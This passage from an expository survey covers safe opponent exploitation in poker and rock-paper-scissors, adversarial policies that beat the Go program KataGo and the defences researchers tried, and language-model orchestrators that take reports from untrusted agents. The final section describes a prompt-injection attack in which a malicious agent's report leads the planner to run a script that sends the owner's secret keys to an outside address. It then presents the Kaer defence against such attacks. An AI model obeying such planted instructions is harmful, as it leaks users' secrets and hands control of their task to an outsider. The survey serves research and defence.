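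This safety reduces winnings against a weak opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. The equilibrium strategy only breaks even. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round, because paper beats rock and loses to scissors. This is the *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against this opponent. But if the opponent switches to scissors, paper loses 1 a round. A strategy's *exploitability* is how far its average result falls below the value of the game when it faces the opponent best suited to beat it. Exploitability is 0 for the equilibrium strategy and 1 for always playing paper.

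One compromise is to play paper with probability *w* and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. This earns 0.4*w* a round if the model is right and risks losing *w* if it is wrong. A player who will risk at most 0.1 a round can set *w* to 0.1 and gain 0.04 if the model is right.

That mixture wastes some of the permitted risk by playing scissors 30% of the time, although scissors loses to the opponent's favourite move. A better strategy plays rock 10 times in 30, paper 13 times and scissors 7 times. It also loses at most 0.1 a round on average, but it gains 0.08 against this opponent. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, call a strategy *ε-safe* if its average result never falls more than ε below the value of the game. The 10-13-7 strategy earns more against this opponent than any other 0.1-safe strategy. Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly is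 easy in rock-paper-scissors but impractical even in games of moderate size.

### Restricted Nash response

In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) present a practical method for larger games. They change the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play as well as possible. They then compute an equilibrium of the changed game. The program's strategy in that equilibrium is called a *restricted Nash response*. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1. They prove that, for any *p* above 0, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than it does.

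In rock-paper-scissors, if *p* is 0.5, the opponent can use its free rounds to play mostly paper and scissors, so that it plays each move a third of the time overall. The program then has nothing to exploit and plays the equilibrium strategy. If *p* is between 5/9 and 5/6, the free rounds are too few to offset the extra rock, and the program plays rock one third of the time and paper two thirds. If *p* is above 5/6, it always plays paper. At exactly 5/9, the changed game has many solutions, including the 10-13-7 strategy.

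| Strategy | Gain per round if the model is right | Largest average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Paper 10% of the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Rock 10, paper 13, scissors 7 times in 30 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Rock one third, paper two thirds | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.40 | 1 |

The first third of the risk buys two thirds of the gain. The simple mixture would gain only 0.13 for the same risk.

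### Results in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they grouped similar hands and computed strategies for a simplified game with 6.45 billion states. They measured results in *millibets*, thousandths of the smaller of the game's two fixed bets. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets a hand.

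They built a best response to each of seven poker programs, typically after watching the program play 5 million hands. Each response did well against its intended opponent but usually badly against the others. They then computed restricted Nash responses, choosing *p* to give each an exploitability of about 100 millibets a hand. The table shows the results, in millibets a hand, for strategies aimed at A60, a weak program, and for a program that played close to equilibrium. The eight opponents are the seven programs and the near-equilibrium program itself.

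| Strategy | Against A60 | Worst result against the other seven | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |

The best response won more than 20 times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did. But against another weak program, it lost almost as much as if it had folded every hand. The restricted response won about a quarter as much from A60 as the best response did, and lost little to any opponent.

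Even a small error in the model can reduce winnings substantially. Two of the seven programs differed only in how long their designers had run the same equilibrium computation. The best response to one won 75 millibets a hand against the other, while the best response to that other program won 106. For restricted responses, the figures were 105 and 111, so using the wrong model reduced winnings by only 6 millibets a hand.

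When Johanson and colleagues varied *p* against two of the programs, the gain rose steeply for the first small increases in exploitability and then flattened out, as in rock-paper-scissors. They measured these gains in the simplified game and against the model itself, so the gains in real play may be smaller.

They also built an adaptive player that chose among four restricted responses according to how well each was doing. In matches of 1,000 hands, it won more than the near-equilibrium program against two competition entrants that nobody had used to build it. An adaptive player that chose among best responses did poorly against the same two entrants. Restricted responses therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that many opponents share.

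### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single value of *p* applies the same confidence to the whole model. After a million hands, a program may have seen an opponent's first decision a million times but never seen some later situations. The 2007 method assumed that the opponent would call, or match the current bet, in every situation missing from the data, so the response could rely on a habit that the opponent did not have.

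In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) tested restricted responses against a slightly too aggressive opponent. Even a perfect response within the simplified game could win only 28 millibets a hand from it. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising *p* made the restricted responses both more exploitable and less profitable. Even a million hands of the opponent playing against itself were useless as data. The method worked only after the opponent had played a special program that never folded, which forced it into unusual situations. An unknown opponent is unlikely to agree to play a million hands against such a program.

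The *data-biased response* sets a separate probability that the opponent will follow the model in each situation, according to how often the program has seen the opponent act there. In one version, the probability rises steadily from zero with no observations to a chosen maximum with ten. Where the program has no data, it prepares for the worst case. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the gains were very small, but so was the added risk unless the maximum was set at 1. The method could also learn something from games the opponent played against itself. Some caution about small samples was essential, because a version that gave full weight to a single observation still did badly against the real opponent.

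Another version sets the probability to *n* / (*n* + *s*) after *n* observations, where *s* controls how quickly confidence grows. If *s* is 1, the probability is 50% after one observation and 90% after nine. Johanson and Bowling prove that this produces the best strategy against the least favourable prior in a certain set. The program does not have to choose a single prior, and such a choice could keep the hospital robot out of the short corridor indefinitely.

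### Feigned weakness

Counting observations protects a program against small samples but not against deception, because an opponent can show the same weakness a thousand times and then stop.

McCracken and Bowling describe the danger for *fictitious play*, which counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to those frequencies. Suppose an opponent has played rock 60 times, paper 20 times and scissors 20 times. The program now plays paper, and the opponent switches to scissors. The program keeps playing paper for 20 more rounds because paper is still the best response to the total counts. When it finally switches to rock, an opponent who has been tracking the same counts switches to paper. If the program played paper throughout the first 100 rounds, the opponent lost about 40 points in those rounds. It can win them back in about 40 more rounds, and after that it is ahead.

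The program cannot wait until its results show that it is losing, because that would take too many hands. In limit hold'em, the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 6,000 millibets because of luck, so a program losing 100 millibets a hand would need about 14,000 hands to establish the loss with 95% confidence.

A limit on exploitability protects the program from the first hand after the opponent switches strategy. The 10-13-7 strategy loses at most 0.1 a round on average, even to an opponent who knows the strategy and chose the bait to produce it. A restricted Nash response has the same kind of protection, provided someone has calculated its exploitability. A data-biased response is less protected if the designer sets the maximum confidence near 1, because a patient opponent can supply the observations that raise confidence to that maximum.

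Limiting the loss per round is not enough if the stakes can change. On average, the 10-13-7 strategy gains 8 points over a hundred rounds of bait at one point each, but it can lose 10 in a single round at 100 points. This is the same tactic as leaving the hospital corridor clear until the emergency delivery. To guard against it, the program has to limit its total loss.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

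McCracken and Bowling's method, Safe Policy Selection, keeps a running budget for possible losses. Before each round, the program considers only strategies whose possible loss fits the budget, and chooses the one that looks best against its model of the opponent. After the round, it adjusts the budget by the strategy's average gain or loss against the opponent's actual move, and adds a small allowance that shrinks over time. In rock-paper-scissors, the allowances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which total about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. The worst possible average loss over those rounds is therefore less than 0.01 a round, and it approaches zero as play continues.

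They added the budget to 24 programs from an international rock-paper-scissors competition, one program at a time. Fifteen scored significantly higher with the budget and none scored significantly lower. Five of the original programs had finished with negative scores, but all 24 finished above zero with the budget. The weakest programs improved most, because their models were wrong most often.

The allowance still lets the program lose a little before it has won anything. Ganzfried and Sandholm looked for a way to exploit an opponent without ever risking the value of the game, even in a short match. They had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) disproved the conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*.

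Their solution depends on *gifts*, which an opponent makes by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the program's equilibrium strategies. Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy. Even if an opponent has played rock a thousand times in a row, a program that switches to paper risks an expected loss in the next round, with no earlier gifts to cover it.

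Suppose the rules gave the opponent a fourth move that loses to everything. Whenever the opponent plays it, the equilibrium strategy gains 1 point. After two such blunders, the program is 2 points ahead and can risk playing paper for two rounds. If the opponent plays scissors both times, the program is back to zero, which is the value of the game. If the opponent keeps playing mostly rock, the program gains 0.4 points a round. The program can risk only the points that its strategy gains on average. A lucky win with the equilibrium strategy against an ordinary move does not count, because the same strategy could as easily have lost.

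An opponent who uses gifts as bait must first lose, on average, at least as much as it later wins back, so the trap cannot make a profit on average. If the bait contains no gifts, the program keeps playing the equilibrium strategy. The disadvantage is that the program also ignores real weaknesses until the opponent makes a costly enough mistake.

Counting gifts in this way requires an exact equilibrium strategy, but large poker programs have only approximate ones. Jeary and Turrini's method therefore guarantees that a program will do no worse than the worst case of the strategy it started with, and counts gifts from that lower level. For example, if a program started with the 10-13-7 strategy, its guaranteed level would be −0.1. Each time the opponent played rock, the strategy would earn 0.2 on average, so the program would record a gift of 0.3. This makes gifts much more common, but some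 of them only bring the program up to what an exact equilibrium strategy would have guaranteed.

### Checking the strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, describe a program that checks the safety of a response after computing it. The program counts how often the opponent takes each kind of action and waits until a frequency differs from equilibrium by more than chance could explain, plus a fixed margin. It then builds a cautious model from the smallest deviation consistent with the data and computes restricted responses for several values of *p*. Before using a response, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds the owner's budget.

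The calculation does not use the model, so errors in the model cannot invalidate it. A program with a poor model wins less than it could, but its average loss per hand stays within the budget, even if the opponent knows the program's strategy and adapts to it.

Li and Huang tested the method mainly in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game used in research. The budget was 0.15 chips a hand. The table shows results against 24 scripted opponents in matches of 800 hands, with gains measured over the last fifth of each match.

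| Method | Average gain, chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for proof of profit, then play a best response | 0.034 | no limit |
| Best response to the model half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

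The simple mixture earned slightly more but could lose almost 14 times the budget. The fixed restricted response did nearly as well as the new method and happened to stay within the budget, so the schedule for choosing *p* added little profit in this test. The check matters because nobody knows in advance which fixed value of *p* will be safe. In a smaller comparison, fixing *p* at 0.7 led to a loss 65% over the budget.

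In one test, the opponent first played with an obvious weakness and, once the program had begun to exploit it, switched to the best possible reply. Over the match, the program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the budget and 1.25 without it. Against an opponent that played the best reply in every hand, the largest expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips, exactly the amount the program had calculated. Across three small games, Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands against such adaptive opponents and found no loss beyond the calculated limit.

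The budget applies to each hand, and the program does not have to earn it first. At 0.15 chips a hand, a perfect adversary could in principle win 750 chips over 5,000 hands. To limit the total loss, an owner would have to add a rule like the one for gifts.

Caution also makes the program slow to exploit opponents. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs about a thousand relevant observations to confirm the difference, but 800 hands provide only tens. When the opponents' weaknesses were spread thinly over many decisions, the program exploited 1 of 12 within 800 hands and 7 of 12 within 5,000. In a slightly larger game, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter, but the program won nothing extra from them because the blunders occurred too rarely for it to confirm them within 800 hands.

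### Where the methods stand

The limits on loss are proven only for two-player zero-sum games with known rules. The proofs do not cover an opponent who can see the program's cards, because that is a different game. The limits apply to the average loss, so the program can still lose much more through bad luck.

The size of the game is another obstacle. Li and Huang's check goes through the whole game and takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini. Libratus, the program that defeated top professionals at that game, relied on playing close to equilibrium. Other recent programs, such as the one in *StratFormer* (2026), learn to recognise and exploit opponents with neural networks. The paper warns that a best response can become highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

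Learning the opponent's strategy is difficult even without deception. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, finds that existing methods can fail to model an opponent who never changes strategy. Part of the problem in poker is that players who fold don't show their cards, so the program can't see which cards led to their decisions. The program can play in ways that lead to more revealed hands, but this costs money. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much a program can observe while keeping its worst-case result above a set floor. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) deals with adapting within a risk budget when the opponent's play changes.

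With three or more players, the equilibrium strategy is no longer safe. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. All three choosing at random is an equilibrium, and each breaks even on average. Everyone showing heads is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would pay 2. If the other two always show heads while the program chooses at random, the program loses an average of 1 a round. The other two need not be hostile or in contact with each other, because each is playing an equilibrium strategy. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) warns more generally that equilibrium play can earn extremely little against opponents who are irrational or follow a different equilibrium.

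In two-player zero-sum games this cannot happen, because any equilibrium strategy for one side is in equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Jeary and Turrini suggest extending their method to several players by using the worst-case result of the program's current strategy as the guaranteed level. In the coin game, that level would be −1 for a program that chooses at random, and no other strategy guarantees more. Programs can still play well without a guarantee. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported a superhuman program for multiplayer poker. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) addresses the related problem of safely recomputing part of a strategy during a game with several players.

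A different problem arises when the players' interests partly coincide, as when two people meet in a hallway. Suppose each gains 1 if they pass and nothing if they block each other. A planner that prepares for the worst steps left or right at random, which guarantees it an average of 0.5. It gives up half of the possible gain to protect itself from someone who could hurt it only by blocking their own way too. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, by Damer and Gini, presents a method for such games that weighs the planner's confidence in a prediction against the risk it will tolerate. If the planner is fairly sure that strangers keep to the right, it can step right more often and pass most of them. But doing so lowers its guarantee, which falls to zero if it always steps right.

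## Go programs beaten by opponents unlike those they trained on

If a poker game is small enough to search completely, researchers can calculate a program's exploitability, which is how much its strategy could lose to a perfect opponent. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, too many for this calculation. But researchers can train an opponent to beat a particular Go program, and the opponent's win rate gives a lower bound on the program's exploitability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although human amateurs can beat this opponent.

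In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### How KataGo plans

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The *policy head* gives each possible next move a probability, and the *value head* estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo combines them in a *tree search*. It follows a line of play to a position it has not yet examined, runs the network there, and uses the result to update the average value of every move along the line. Each pass is a *visit*. In the standard form of this search, every step follows the move with the highest

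Q(*a*) + *c* · P(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the average value of move *a* so far for the player whose turn it is, P(*a*) is the probability that the policy head gives *a*, and *c* is a constant. *N* is the total number of visits to the position, and *n*(*a*) is the number of those that continued with *a*. The second term favours moves to which the policy head gives a high probability and moves that the search has tried less often.

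The search uses the same rule and network for the opponent's turns as for KataGo's own, so KataGo implicitly models its opponent as a copy of itself. Training reinforces this model because KataGo plays against itself, then adjusts the policy head to predict the moves the search chose and the value head to predict who won.

Preparing for a strong opponent is sensible in a zero-sum game, and this search would produce something close to a worst-case plan if the value head were always right. But the simulated opponent is a copy of KataGo, so it has the same blind spots. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the simulated opponent rarely tries to capture it. KataGo therefore relies on an unstated behaviour assumption, that opponents will not steer towards positions its network misjudges.

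### An opponent trained against one program

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary using what they call *victim-play*. The adversary started with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary's search reached one of KataGo's turns, it drew a move from KataGo's policy head. The adversary therefore had a fairly accurate model of KataGo, but KataGo's model of the adversary was wrong.

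The adversary had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not read or change the network's weights. In games, it could only place stones or pass. Because a random player almost always loses to KataGo, the adversary began by playing early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against this patched version, and it learned to exploit a different weakness.

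### The cyclic attack

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and eventually captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A run-time monitor based on this estimate would detect the problem too late.

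| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last row covers only 50 games, so the adversary's true win rate there could be from about 58% to 83%, but it probably still wins more than half the time.

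The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. Earlier researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve. The adversary gains nothing from searching more than 600 visits a move, which suggests that it does not win by reading further ahead than KataGo.

### Why deeper search does not reliably help

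Search corrects evaluation errors best when they are independent. If the network rates one position slightly too high and the next too low, the average over thousands of positions is more accurate than a single estimate. But a ring of stones that the network wrongly rates as safe is present in almost every position the search examines, so the average contains the same error.

Search could still find the capture by playing it out, but the policy head directs most visits to other moves. As long as the value head rates all moves about equally, the rule above divides visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. Suppose the capture takes five moves by the adversary, and the policy head gives each a probability of 10%. Only one visit in 100,000 then follows all five, even if KataGo's replies are fixed. A search of 4,096 visits will probably never reach the capture, and one of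 10 million will reach it about 100 times. If the capture takes seven such moves, a search of 10 million visits will reach it about once.

Once the search finds a capture, it explores that line more, and the estimate starts to improve. This is consistent with the adversary's lower win rate against deeper searches. But KataGo has to find the danger while it can still save the ring, and the adversary can start preparing many moves before the capture. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes a program more robust, but not fully robust on its own.

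### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. They wanted a program that would not make losing blunders that humans avoid, that would require a lot of compute to train an adversary against, and that could overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

KataGo's developers had already introduced the first defence after an early version of the attack appeared. From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training started from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a defended network that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later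 networks, which had received more than twice as much of this defensive training.

The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, KataGo usually learned to beat the adversaries it had already trained against, but it kept losing to new ones.

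The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, which combines information from neighbouring points and needs many layers to connect distant parts of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. A *transformer* can connect any two points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on one. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans.

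They trained new adversaries against all three defences.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attack's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
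| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the *gift attack* (first row), which does not involve a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and must then capture one in return. But Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier whole-board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that this rule blocks KataGo's capture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo should have been able to avoid this, because its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

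The gift attack loses effectiveness faster than the cyclic attacks when KataGo searches more, probably because the critical exchange lasts only a few moves, so a moderate search can play it out. Even so, 512 visits is well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider this network superhuman.

The cyclic attack also became less effective against the December 2023 network at greater depth. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work on the research institute FAR.AI's website, reports a win rate of 27% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues used a different adversary against the May 2024 network, so that adversary's 56% win rate at the same depth does not mean that KataGo had become weaker.

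The defences made attacks harder. Against an undefended network, the original adversary quickly learned to win even when KataGo searched deeply, whereas some of the new adversaries stopped improving. But each new adversary needed much less computing than the program it attacked, about 6% as much for the gift attack and 26% for the last of the nine rounds. The adversaries varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Humans find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's defence against one often failed against the next.

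The transformer's losses show that convolution is not the only cause. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that meets only opponents that play as it does may never have to correct an error they share. They allow that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem. Theirs had only about 563 days of training on one V100 graphics processor, compared with more than 15,000 for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked.

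They suggest training against many more kinds of attack, or against a population of different strategies. The first would require a way to find attacks with less computing, since finding them took 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment. Another option is a program that keeps learning while an adversary probes it. The victims in these experiments were all frozen, so the adversary could train against a fixed opponent.

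### How much the attacker's access mattered

It is reasonable to object that the experiments gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. A tournament opponent cannot run KataGo's network on millions of positions before a game. Most people also could not pay to train the original cyclic adversary, which took the equivalent of about six years on a single V100 GPU. KataGo came out in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did, despite years of use by professionals and enthusiasts.

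This access is realistic for KataGo, because anyone can download the program and practise against a private copy, but less so for a program that its owner keeps secret. Wang and colleagues tested this case by playing their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. An owner might tolerate losing that often, but a player who loses to amateurs should win almost no games against either program. The wins suggest that the programs share a weakness, although the adversary was poorly prepared to exploit it in programs other than KataGo.

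The results with human players are stronger evidence. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server that the team did not control. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other people have used the attack against more programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

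The attacker therefore needed access to discover the weakness but not to use it. Keeping a program secret offers little protection if a public program has the same flaw. However, the human results don't show that someone could have found the attack without access, because Pelrine learned it from an adversary trained with KataGo's network.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these attacks. *Extra Networks*, a page on the project's training site, mentions that work on blind spots and particular misjudgements continued through 2025. It also describes specialised networks whose strength in normal games is a poor guide to their weaknesses. One, released in April 2025, was probably as strong as the official networks in normal games, or slightly stronger, but might lack some of the latest corrections. Another, from September 2025, seems to have been optimised to beat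 superhuman opponents and "might be fragile" in unfamiliar situations.

Volunteers contributed two strong new networks to KataGo's main training run in March and April 2026. The project rates its networks using nearly two million games they played against one another. It uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but warns that the ratings may still be slightly inflated because no outside programs take part. An adversary like the one that captures rings would not affect these ratings because it doesn't play in the rating games.

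Researchers have also returned to the network's design. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues presented a network that mixes seven convolutional blocks with three transformer blocks, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained it on a million human games and compared it with a purely convolutional network trained the same way. Both then played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The mixed network lost to the attack in 23.9% of games, and the convolutional one in 70.4%.

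The mixed network clearly recognises rings better and was also stronger in ordinary games, but it faced only an adversary trained against a different program. KataGo's hand-written positions had stopped the same adversary completely, until Wang and colleagues trained it further. The mixed network would need to be tested against an adversary trained further against it before anyone could call it robust.

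KataGo itself has since added transformers. The release notes for version 1.16.5 list experimental support for training them, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that the project released transformer networks in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, which sells computer analysis of Go games, says these networks make "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Its report gives no figures and does not mention cyclic attacks, so it does not show whether the new networks still misjudge rings.

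### Average strength and the worst case

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap in his favour in each game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values that handicap at about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin won the deciding game with calm, territorial play, and said afterwards that he could not be sure of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones.

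Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that the best human still needs a substantial head start to compete with KataGo in ordinary play. Pelrine, who is not a top professional, had beaten an earlier version after giving it a nine-stone head start. The versions and settings differed, so the results are not exactly comparable, but knowing one blind spot more than made up for the difference in ordinary strength between Pelrine and the program.

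Shin also said that KataGo "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind. One would expect this from a planner that models its opponent as a copy of itself, because a gamble that works only if the opponent makes a human mistake looks useless against an opponent that wouldn't make it. However, KataGo can adapt to handicap games, and the newspaper reports don't describe the settings used in the match.

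Average strength measures how a program does against the opponents it has met, weighted by how often each situation arises. Suppose dangerous rings occur in one ordinary game in 10,000, and KataGo loses every such game. Fixing the flaw would raise its overall win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Between evenly matched programs, that is less than a tenth of an Elo point, whereas KataGo's developers estimate that doubling a program's speed adds 150 to 250 points. Neither ratings nor ordinary self-play would therefore give much reason to fix the flaw. But an adversary can bring about a ring in almost every game and use the flaw to win most of them.

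Playing strength gives some protection, since deeper search and further training made the attacks succeed less often or require more computation. A perfect player would have no weakness to exploit, but a program can be far better than any human and still be far from perfect. Go has too many possible positions for anyone to check how far.

Attacking a program tests its worst case better than playing more ordinary games, but a failed attack proves little. After the nine rounds of defence, the separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but the adversary from the last round won 42% against the same network even at 65,536 visits. An owner who had tried only the separately trained adversary might have considered the program nearly safe at 4,096 visits.

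## Language-model planners that take reports from untrusted agents

A planner built on a language model reads what other agents write, so an adversarial agent can try to influence the plan by putting instructions or false information in its reports. A Go opponent, by contrast, can influence KataGo's plan only by placing stones or passing.

In a common design, a program called an *orchestrator* has a language-model planner divide a user's request into subtasks and assign each one to an agent, usually another language model with a few tools. One agent might read files, another browse the web and a third write code. The agents report back, and if something has gone wrong, the planner revises the rest of the plan.

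Such revisions are often unavoidable. If a user asks for a company's third-quarter revenue, the file agent may find that the figure is not in the user's files. The planner then has to add a web search to the plan. The agents take orders from the planner, but it doesn't control what they do or report, so they are outside agents even though they belong to its team.

### How a report can redirect a plan

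A false report can mislead any planner, as one did when it sent the hospital robot to a storeroom. A language model is also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model should treat only as information. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence of the same name, gives an example. A malicious coding agent reports that it lacks some data and adds an instruction to run a certain script. The planner adds this step to the revised plan, and the script sends the owner's secret keys to an outside address. Security researchers call this *control hijacking*, because the agent redirects the whole task without breaking into the orchestrator.

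Magentic-One, an orchestrated system without a defence against such attacks, reads every agent's reply before it chooses the next agent and writes its instructions. It can therefore adapt to almost anything an agent reports, whether true or invented. ControlValve, an earlier defence, derives two sets of rules from the user's request before work begins. One set limits which agents may act and in what order, and the other limits the instructions they may receive.

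Mallick and colleagues, whose system Kaer competes with ControlValve, argue that rules fixed in advance work badly for replanning, because rules that allow for every surprise permit nearly everything. If the system rewrites the rules during the task based on agents' reports, an adversary can influence them. Kaer instead lets an agent tell the planner what kind of failure occurred, but not describe it in its own words.

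### What Kaer trusts and what it checks

Kaer trusts the orchestrator, the language model that plans, the servers that provide tools and models, and a registry of what each agent can do, but not the agents that carry out the subtasks. It also relies on two kinds of policy. The user's *task policy* lists the capabilities that the task may use, such as browsing the web or running code. Each agent's *agent policy* lists the other agents that may receive its output.

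A plan in Kaer is a sequence of subtasks, each with one agent. The orchestrator accepts a plan only if it meets four conditions:

- Each subtask uses only capabilities that its agent offers.
- Each subtask uses only capabilities that the task policy allows.
- If a subtask uses the output of an earlier one, the earlier agent's policy allows the later agent to receive it.
- A later subtask uses the output of every subtask except the last.

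The orchestrator can check all four conditions by comparing lists, without using a language model. If a plan violates any of them, the orchestrator tells the planner which ones and requests another plan. After a fixed number of invalid plans, it abandons the task.

During execution, every request for a tool or a language model goes through a *gateway*. The gateway forwards a request only if it comes from the agent whose turn it is and falls under a capability granted for that agent's subtask. Agents cannot contact one another directly, and they see neither the full plan nor any output that their subtask doesn't need.

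The gateway does not check how an agent uses a permitted tool, so an agent allowed to delete files can delete the wrong ones. Mallick and colleagues exclude such misuse from their threat model, along with the correctness of agents' output.

### One failed subtask

An agent that cannot finish its subtask reports one or more reasons from a fixed list of 12, including a temporary tool fault, an ambiguous instruction, a missing input, and information it could not find. An agent can therefore send 4,095 different reports, but none of them can contain a file name, a web address or an instruction. The gateway reports a thirteenth reason when an agent doesn't answer in time.

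The planner receives each reason with a list of suggested repairs, which it may ignore. It can change the plan only with seven operators.

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Re-execute | Runs a subtask again unchanged |
| Revise directive | Gives a subtask new instructions |
| Rescope | Changes the capabilities a subtask may use |
| Reassign | Gives a subtask to another agent, with a new set of capabilities |
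| Insert | Adds a subtask |
| Prune | Removes a subtask |
| Rewire | Connects a subtask to the output of an earlier one, or disconnects it |

Suppose a user asks for the average delivery time to each ward of a hospital. In the initial plan, the file agent reads the delivery log, and the coding agent then calculates the averages using a table of ward names. The file agent finishes, but the coding agent finds that the log identifies wards only by code and that nobody has given it the table, so it reports a missing input.

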